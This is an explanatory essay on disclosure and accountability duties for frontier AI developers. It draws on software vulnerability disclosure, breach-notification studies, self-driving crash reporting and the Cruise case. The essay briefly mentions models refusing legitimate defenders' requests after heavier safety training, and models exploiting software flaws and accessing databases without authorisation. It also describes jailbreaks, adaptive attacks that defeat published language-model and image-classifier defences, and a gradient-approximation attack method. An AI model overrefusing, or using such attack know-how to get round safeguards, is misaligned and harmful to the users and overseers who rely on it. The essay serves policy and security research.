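# Transparency and accountability duties for AI systems deployed where security is at stake

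## The case for making developers answer for deployed AI

Transparency and accountability duties require companies that build AI systems to tell outsiders how those systems behave, and make the companies face consequences if that information is false, late or missing. Some of these duties began as companies' own promises, and others are now law under the European Union's AI Act and statutes that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several laws identify these companies by the amount of computing power used to train their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because a system's abilities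 bear more directly on its risks than the computing power used to train it.

### What a deployed system consists of

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. A deployed system is a model in real use together with its tools, safeguards and monitoring. Tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a connection to a company's database let the model act. Safeguards include the training that makes a model decline certain requests, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Monitoring means keeping logs and having software or staff search them for misuse and faults. All of these parts affect safety. For example, a model that can only write text can describe an attack on a server, but giving it a command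 line and a network connection may enable it to carry out the attack.

Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet, on servers the developer controls. The developer can therefore retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, loosen a filter or add a tool after release, while the customer's software keeps sending requests to the same address. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about a system can become misleading within days or weeks. With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the developer can publish a new version but cannot recall the old copies.

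A model used only inside the company that developed it is still deployed. A developer may use a model this way for months before releasing it, or never release it, and until it is released outsiders have no product to test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes four kinds of information that developers could give about such models: what they can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply, and who inside the company oversees them.

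### Where security is at stake

A setting is security-critical if a failure or an attack there could compromise computer networks, essential services, public safety or national defence.

An AI system may itself be the intruder in a computer network. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed external databases without authorisation. In July 2026, an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested the new reporting laws.

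Power grids depend on AI in more ordinary ways. Utilities in New York use it to predict outages and electricity use, among other things. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, as Robert Walton reported in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns included cyberattacks, misconfiguration and hallucinations (false outputs that look sound). Its order suggests that it did not have a full list. The utilities may not know much more about individual decisions. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is only one person's judgement, but a developer's published test results would not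 fill the gap it describes.

The armed forces are a large enough customer to insist on checks before they sign, while a town's water company mostly has to accept the product as it is. The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to versions of ChatGPT and Grok through its GenAI.mil platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). By the official count, more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon approved the OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

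### Transparency, accountability and three audiences

Transparency means giving people outside the company information about a system. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can check the explanation and impose consequences. A developer can be very transparent but barely accountable, or the reverse. It might publish a 200-page system card, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards, and answer to nobody for the errors in it. Or it might open its records to a regulator under strict secrecy, which makes it accountable even though the public learns almost nothing.

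In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat transparency as a means to accountability, but one that often falls short unless someone verifies what the company discloses. They want information that people can understand and check, and they ask who is best placed to use each item. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report, and its slogan of "trust but verify" shaped the California law that followed.

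They argue that the public is often the right audience, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms before an agency with few staff does. But attackers and rivals can also read anything made public. A regulator can receive more information in confidence and may have the power to demand documents and punish lies, but it needs staff who understand what it receives. An auditor independently checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine model internals, governance records and the allocation of computing power, then publish their conclusions without revealing the confidential details. However, an auditor cannot fine anyone, and has a reason to be lenient if the developer is paying for the audit.

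### The argument in premises

The case for binding duties runs as follows.

1. Developers hold most of the evidence about how safe and secure their systems are.
2. Other people bear much of the harm when a system fails or somebody misuses it.
3. Outsiders cannot check a developer's safety claims from public information.
4. Competition rewards developers for silence, or at least does not reward them for candour.
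5. Therefore the law should require disclosure, independent parties should verify it, and sanctions should stand behind it.

The first four premises are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. The conclusion also depends on a judgement that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it, and on a further empirical prediction that the harm the duties prevent will outweigh the burdens they impose. Supporters of regulation do not always state that prediction, and it is the hardest part of the argument to test in advance.

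The claim that developers hold the evidence is fairly well supported. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. But developers can hold evidence without understanding it. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. A utility or a hospital may also hold evidence about failures in use, which the developer's records cover only in part.

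A developer bears part of the harm when its system fails, since it can lose customers and face lawsuits. If the failure causes a blackout, the affected households bear the rest, even though they didn't choose the model. Bommasani and colleagues contrast AI with seat belts, which protect the drivers who wear them, whereas nobody can individually opt out of the effects of a technology that the whole society uses.

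*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose publicly. Most publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell whether a company softened or left out bad results. Outsiders can try the product themselves, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or even legal action.

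The premise about competition is the weakest. It is that careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make the same claims for less, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful ones more, a problem economists call adverse selection. The fall in the transparency index's average score, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, seems to fit this account. But the 2025 edition used new criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and part of the drop may come from that change. Scores also varied widely between companies. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and firms that sell mainly to businesses did better than those that sell to consumers, which suggests, contrary to the premise, that some buyers do reward disclosure.

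Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how much each company cares about transparency. Yet the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that these firms want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. For many of the most opaque topics, they do not expect market forces to bring improvement. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is enough for the argument: competition does not force every developer into silence, but it has not brought full disclosure from the companies that build the most capable systems.

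### Objections

Critics of disclosure duties make five main objections, and people who favour the duties concede something to most of them.

- Disclosure helps attackers, since a precise account of a safeguard is also a guide to getting round it.
- It exposes trade secrets, such as training methods that cost a great deal to develop.
- It burdens developers, who may have to file similar reports in several jurisdictions and pay for audits whose price rises with their depth.
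- It produces paperwork without safety, if companies learn to satisfy the form and change nothing else.
- It punishes those who report candidly, because a frank system card can become an exhibit against the company that wrote it.

The first two are objections to publishing, and they have less force against telling a regulator or an auditor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* answers them with high-level public summaries, redaction and secure audits. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms. Redaction, however, makes disclosures harder to trust. In its Preparedness Framework, its written policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing and the reasoning behind major deployments, but says it may redact or summarise "to protect intellectual property or safety" (quoted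 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Only someone who has seen the full text can tell whether a redacted paragraph contains instructions for an attack or an embarrassing result.

A harder objection to answer is that accountability may discourage candour. In October 2026 CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was demanding information from both companies. The commentator Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that such scrutiny makes system cards and incident logs start to look like evidence. If so, a developer that tests little and records less faces less legal risk than one that looks hard for faults. A law can weaken this incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than disclosed faults, but it probably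 cannot remove it, since an honest report of harm will always be useful to the people who suffered it.

### One claim, followed through four links

Any scheme of this kind needs a duty to disclose, a check on what the developer discloses, a recipient who can understand the report, and a consequence. To see why, suppose a developer announces that "our model refuses to help with cyberattacks".

A developer's claim that its AI system refuses to help with attacks is advertising unless it can be tested. A duty would make the developer state which version of the model it tested, with which tools and filters, which requests it counted as seeking help with an attack, and how often the system refused. The developer might report, for example, that the system refused 99 percent of 2,000 plainly worded requests. The duty should also cover disguised requests, such as those from a user who pretends to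 be running an authorised security exercise, and it should require an update when the system changes. If the developer adds a tool for running code in March, a figure from January no longer describes the current system. The definition of "help" also needs care, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders.

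An outsider with an ordinary account has only black-box access, which is enough to refute a claim of perfect refusal with a single successful attempt but can never confirm the 99 percent figure. An auditor with the test records can also check whether the developer ran the test five times and reported the best run, which the outsider cannot see. With white-box access, which extends to the weights and internal workings, the auditor could also find out whether the model itself refuses or a filter blocks the requests. If only the filter blocks them, anyone who stole the weights would have a model that helps.

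An untrained official at the state agency that receives the report may find the 99 percent figure reassuring, even though an attacker can automate the requests. If each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail every time and an attacker can learn from each refusal, so the true figure could be lower or much higher. A capable official would know to ask for results from repeated and adaptive attempts, and would know which utilities or network operators to warn.

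Finally, suppose the auditor discovers that the developer threw out the test runs in which the model complied instead of refusing. Unless a regulator can then fine the developer or order a correction, or a customer such as the Pentagon can suspend its approval, the developer has lost nothing by cheating and its honest competitors have paid for their tests in vain. What triggers the penalty matters more than its size. If the developer were fined the same amount for truthfully reporting a refusal rate of 80 percent, it would have good reason to run fewer tests the next year.

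## What earlier disclosure rules achieved, from software flaws to self-driving cars

Duties to disclose safety failures are older than frontier AI. Since about 2000, software companies have faced deadlines, set by others, for the publication of flaws in their products. American companies have had to tell customers about stolen personal data since 2003, and a federal agency has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. These rules offer some evidence on whether disclosure prevents enough harm to justify its burdens. Nobody can yet measure this for AI laws.

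### Kerckhoffs's principle and the dispute over secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a paper on military ciphers, arguing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army cannot count on hiding how its cipher works, because manuals fall into enemy hands and clerks change sides. It can also replace a key much faster than a whole system. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

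Cryptographers almost all accept this principle. Many security engineers extend it to software in general and dismiss "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. This extension depends on friendly experts studying a published design and reporting its faults before hostile ones exploit them. Military officers tend to assume the opposite, that disclosure helps the enemy. The legal scholar Peter Swire set out to explain why both camps could be right in their own field. He asked on the Full Disclosure mailing list how "generalizable" Kerckhoffs's assumption was.

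*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. By the researcher's own account, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Burglars could use the method at once, while landlords faced a bill for new locks. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended publishing such flaws in eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, arguing that under secrecy "everything is kept quiet, and nothing improves". Publication may raise the risk this year and still lead to better locks in ten years.

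### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

In software, researchers and vendors settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it before making it public.

1. A researcher finds a flaw, such as a way to run commands on someone else's mail server, and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher sends the report to the vendor. If the vendor does not answer, or if many products share the flaw, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
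3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, works out which versions contain it and writes a patch. The flaw gets a public catalogue number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.
4. The vendor releases the patch with a notice that tells users how urgent it is.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, often some weeks later so that users have time to install the patch.
6. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher publishes anyway.

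The CERT Coordination Center by default gives vendors 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Project Zero, Google's security research team, allows 90 days, and if the vendor delivers a patch in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing details. Its limit drops to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing the affected vendor and product within a week of each report, without describing the flaw.

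Vendors need a deadline because they pay for the patch while their customers suffer most of the attacks. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this as a game in which a public body chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor in the model usually patches later than is best for society, so the public body does better with a shorter period of secrecy. Giving the vendor more time also does not always produce a better patch.

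Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested how disclosure affected real vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and estimated the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so at any given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a 1 percent chance of patching on each day, for example, disclosure would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to about 27. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors generally patched severe flaws faster.

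The effect is harder to see in raw figures. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used data the same researchers had released to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched. The curves did not support the popular belief that publicity brings quicker patches. A raw comparison can mislead here, because people who find flaws may privately report the ones that vendors would hurry to fix anyway. The 2010 estimate adjusts for severity and other differences, but it depends on that adjustment being right. It also describes vendors of more than twenty years ago, many of whom had no security team.

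Disclosure speeds up patches, but attackers read the same notices. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examined both vendors and attackers. Vendors responded quickly to immediate disclosure, but attacks also became more frequent, at least for a while. This result supports the private period in coordinated disclosure as much as the deadline.

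### What breach-notification laws did

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned. Legislators expected that people who were notified could freeze their credit or close an account, and that companies would invest in security to avoid having to notify anyone. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* explains that companies have this incentive because the laws make them bear more of the cost that their carelessness imposes on others.

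Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, put the average reduction in identity theft at 6.1 percent. They used the fact that states adopted their laws at different times. From the Federal Trade Commission they obtained complaints for 50 states over 16 half-year periods, 800 observations in all, and fitted in essence this equation:

log(identity thefts) = β × (law in force) + controls + state effect + period effect

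The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona always having more identity theft than Iowa, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment and other fraud. β is the change associated with having a law after accounting for all of these.

A 2008 draft study of data breach notification laws found "no statistically significant effect" on identity theft, as quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, and Schneier on Security gave the draft's average reduction as 2 percent. Using data up to 2009, a later manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues reported a 5.7 percent reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. Stricter laws did no better than weak ones. The data were complaints about identity theft of every kind, including theft that began with a stolen wallet,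 because victims often do not know how a thief got their details. The researchers attribute the fall to theft that began with a breach, but their data cannot show this directly.

According to the manuscript, the effect may have been small because many people did not act on breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it. In a separate survey, 44 percent of identity-theft victims had ignored the letters.

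In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined which parts of the laws mattered. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights to match the adopting state's earlier rates of reported identity theft, and measured how far the two diverged after adoption.

| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
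|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data, for example if the thief also took the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

The increase in the last row is surprising. Kesari suggests that companies may build better security so that they can investigate a breach, show that the risk is low and earn an exemption. An earlier regression study by Sullivan and Maniff found effects in the opposite direction for low-risk exemptions, encryption rules and time limits, so the results in those rows should be treated with caution. In both studies, notifying regulators and credit agencies is associated with less reported identity theft. These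 organizations have staff and tools that most people who get a letter lack, although Kesari's method cannot show exactly what they did with the reports.

Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after the laws, and no decrease in data misuse over the longer term. The number of breaches is a poor measure by itself because a law that requires companies to report them will increase the number on record, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned. The finding on misuse is harder to dismiss. Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that inconsistent standards and poor public information explain the results, and they favour a single national law.

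Customers do not seem to punish companies much either. In 2014 thieves took 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the home-improvement chain. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 of its stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks. If customers were angry, the stores near a rival should have lost more business, but the study found no such loss. The estimate for sales is imprecise and could hide a fall of more than 10 percent, but the estimate for customer visits is tighter and allows for a fall of only about 5 percent. The study covers only one retailer, but it gives little support to the idea that embarrassment alone will discipline a company.

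### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: many programmers inspect and repair public code | Information sharing: banks warn one another about a fraud in progress |
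| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: a street map | Military: the position of a minefield |

Secrecy protects a system better when attackers get few attempts. It works well against a first assault on a fortress, because the attackers learn where the traps are only by falling into them, but badly for a firewall or a mass-market program, which hackers can easily probe thousands of times. Swire's model therefore includes how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, praised the paper on the Shostack + Friends Blog but objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allows. The objection is serious in practice, because a company that wants to keep a secret can always assume that attackers would learn a great deal from it. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds that the effects on security and competition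 are largely separate questions, so a company may have a good commercial reason to stay silent but no security reason.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose a more detailed test. Disclosure does little extra harm if attackers would have found the information anyway, or could not use it. It does more good if an effective fix exists and reaches users quickly and cheaply. Ordinary software flaws usually meet these conditions, because other people are likely to find them, a programmer can often write a complete patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. A new biological virus does not meet them if nobody can make a vaccine for it. The framework covers only deliberate misuse, and leaves out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public control.

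Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly because AI researchers had borrowed their arguments from software security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics used the same security terms to reply that secrecy was futile, and two master's students built a version of the model to prove it. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software, where users can install a patch. No patch protects people from harms such as fake product reviews.

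Today's general-purpose models meet some of the conditions and fail others. If a researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training, others will probably find it too, because anyone with an account can experiment with prompts all day. Keeping it secret therefore gives little protection. Models are now good at finding flaws in software, which makes independent discovery of those flaws more likely too. Secrecy protects more when only the developer's staff can use a model, since outsiders have no way to probe it for weaknesses.

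The main difficulty is finding good fixes. A programmer who patches ordinary code can point to the faulty lines and explain why the new ones are correct. A model's behaviour arises from billions of weights acting together, so nobody can edit out a jailbreak in the same way. The developer can train the model to refuse the jailbreak's wording or add a filter that catches it, but a paraphrase may still work, and heavier training may make the model refuse legitimate requests.

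Distributing fixes, by contrast, can work better than it does for ordinary software. One update on the developer's servers protects every customer of a hosted model within minutes, but it doesn't protect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A report about the same flaw could therefore be safe to publish after a week if the model is hosted, but could help attackers indefinitely if the model is open-weight.

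### Defences that failed under examination

The longest record of outsiders examining AI safeguards comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. To make one, an attacker with full access to the model calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, then changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process. By 2018 researchers were publishing many defences that seemed to stop this attack.

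*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who could see the whole model. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the gradient, which made the standard attack fail but left the classifier as vulnerable as before. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker.

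One of their methods is simple to follow. Suppose a defence first cleans the picture x with a step g and then passes the result to a classifier f. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker cannot calculate one for the combined system f(g(x)). But cleaning barely changes the picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as though it did nothing when calculating the direction of the next step:

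∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(x), with the right-hand side evaluated at g(x)

The direction is slightly wrong each time but good enough over many steps. Against defences that added randomness, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the seven defences ended with 0 percent accuracy.

The two defences that did not spoil the gradient both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better one still labelled 47 percent of the altered pictures correctly, and Athalye and colleagues did not overturn its claims. They had excluded two papers that offered mathematical proofs of security and one that assumed an attacker without access to the model, so their result does not cover those approaches. For the defences that did spoil the gradient, the inventors had mostly run attacks designed for other systems. An honest developer can make the same mistake when reporting that a safeguard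 resisted every test.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient, for example that a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the list as a test to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence could pass it and still appear strong because of a spoiled gradient. An audit standard for AI systems could fail in the same way if companies learn to satisfy a fixed list of tests.

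Later work repeated the pattern. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attacks tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and from instructions hidden in documents the models read. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

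Outside examination was therefore very effective at exposing weak safeguards but much less so at producing strong ones. It can still prevent harm, because an electricity company that learns how easily a filter fails can keep the model away from its control systems, even if no one repairs the filter. To make that decision, the company needs the failure rate and the test conditions, but not the exact wording of the attack.

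### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Carmakers in the United States do not need federal approval before they sell a vehicle with automated driving, so regulators rely heavily on oversight after the sale. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a Standing General Order that required companies to report certain crashes. It covered driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, and automated driving systems, which need no supervision. A crash counted if the system had been running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag, within one day of learning of them, and send an update after ten days. A company that failed to report risked a fine of up to $22,992 a day at the rates then in force.

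The first ten months of reports listed 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas, and 130 with automated driving systems. These counts can't be used to rank the companies, because NHTSA did not collect the distance each fleet had driven, and carmakers whose vehicles automatically send back data learn of crashes that their rivals would miss. Companies could also ask the agency to keep their crash descriptions confidential.

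The reports were more useful for identifying problems to investigate. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system after identifying four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

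NHTSA amended the order several times, most extensively in 2025, after companies had complained about the paperwork. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report serious crashes. They must report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a crash with driver assistance merely because the car was towed. The longer deadline may improve first reports, which companies used to write before they had studied the data. The narrower scope will exclude some trivial scrapes, but also some early signs of faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

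### The Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

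Cruise told officials and journalists about the first part. By the next morning, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In meetings that day, staff planned to show regulators the full video rather than describe what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA on 3 October and its update ten days later. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging.

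California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only footage ending with the first stop and learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The department obtained the full footage on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, received it on 19 October, and four bodies then took action.

| Body | Action | Penalty |
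|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, citing both unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation | Immediate end to driverless operation in the state |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Suspended its permits for driverless passenger service the same day; approved a settlement in June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Agreed a consent order in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
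| US Department of Justice | Charged Cruise in November 2024 with filing a false report, and deferred prosecution under an agreement | $500,000, and three years of compliance duties |

Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. A review that a company pays for can uncover a great deal and still reach milder conclusions than prosecutors do. Quinn Emanuel's review for Cruise, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Ten months later, in its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

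The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and by the end of 2023 its chief executive had resigned and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the scandal was probably only one cause. Even so, a competitor watching the case would have learned that a company could lose its right to operate for leaving out of a report that its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

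### Which lessons carry over to general-purpose models

The Cruise omission came to light because the company did not control all the evidence. An emergency crew had freed the injured woman, and two regulators compared what they had heard. If an AI model helps an intruder get into a water company's network, the only traces may be in the developer's logs and the water company's, and neither company may realise what happened. A reporting duty copied from road safety would also need a duty to keep those logs and someone outside the developer with the power to read them.

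Defining a reportable event is also harder for general-purpose AI models than for cars. It is easy to establish whether an airbag inflated, and a 30-second window determines whether the automated system was involved. But a general-purpose model's bad advice may contribute to a breach months later, through several other programs and a human decision. Rules for such models have to use vaguer triggers, which leave developers more room to decide that nothing reportable occurred. But developers of hosted models can count requests as easily as carmakers count miles, so an AI regulator could ask for the usage totals needed to calculate incident rates. NHTSA never collected these totals for cars.

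The breach-law studies suggest sending detailed reports to recipients who can act on them, such as a regulator with technical staff or the operators of affected networks. They give little reason to rely on public embarrassment. Some AI customers, especially armed forces and large companies that test products before they buy, may be more demanding than Home Depot's, but only if they receive reports they can use.

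Disclosure deadlines carry over to hosted models, but they apply to quick protective steps rather than permanent fixes. A developer can rarely promise to remove a weakness for good within 90 days, but it can restrict a tool, add a filter or warn customers within days. Researchers who report flaws in AI models are already adapting the software practice in this way. Open-weight models have no equivalent of step four, the patch that reaches everyone, so a researcher who publishes a working attack after 90 days may be giving it to attackers whose targets cannot defend themselves. It then makes more sense to publish a warning and the measured failure rate, and to share the attack itself only with those who need it to protect their systems.

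## Voluntary reports and promises by AI developers, 2018 to 2026

AI developers published safety information for years before any law required it. They began with short documents about individual models and later added promises to governments and written policies on severe risks. Those who argue for binding duties assume that competition alone will not lead developers to publish enough of this information, although there is a well-known argument in economics that it should.

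### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers describe every model they release in a standard form called a model card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the form's nine sections: the model, its intended use, the "factors" examined, the measures of performance, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. Under "factors" the developer names the groups and conditions that might affect performance, and then reports results for each, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. The proposal's two examples were a program that detects smiles and one that rates comments for toxicity. A card was meant to run to a page or two, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared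 artificial intelligence models* (2021).

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate effect on downloads. Users seem to reward disclosure a little, though they may just prefer a model that comes with instructions.

System cards for frontier models are longer and deal mostly with severe risks. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and reports tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 recent cards from nine developers, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. A card's length is a poor guide to its content because each developer chooses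 its own tests and how to describe them.

Many companies build agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on top of another company's model. The model's card contains little information about how such an agent behaves once it has tools, a memory and permission to act. Of the 30 agents surveyed in the AI Agent Index, only four had their own system cards. The researchers considered 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those had published safety evaluations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

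### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. The fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists them. The companies would:

- test systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
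- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- publicly report what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as preventing cancer.

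Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The fact sheet set no deadline for the public reports and no penalty for a company that broke its promises.

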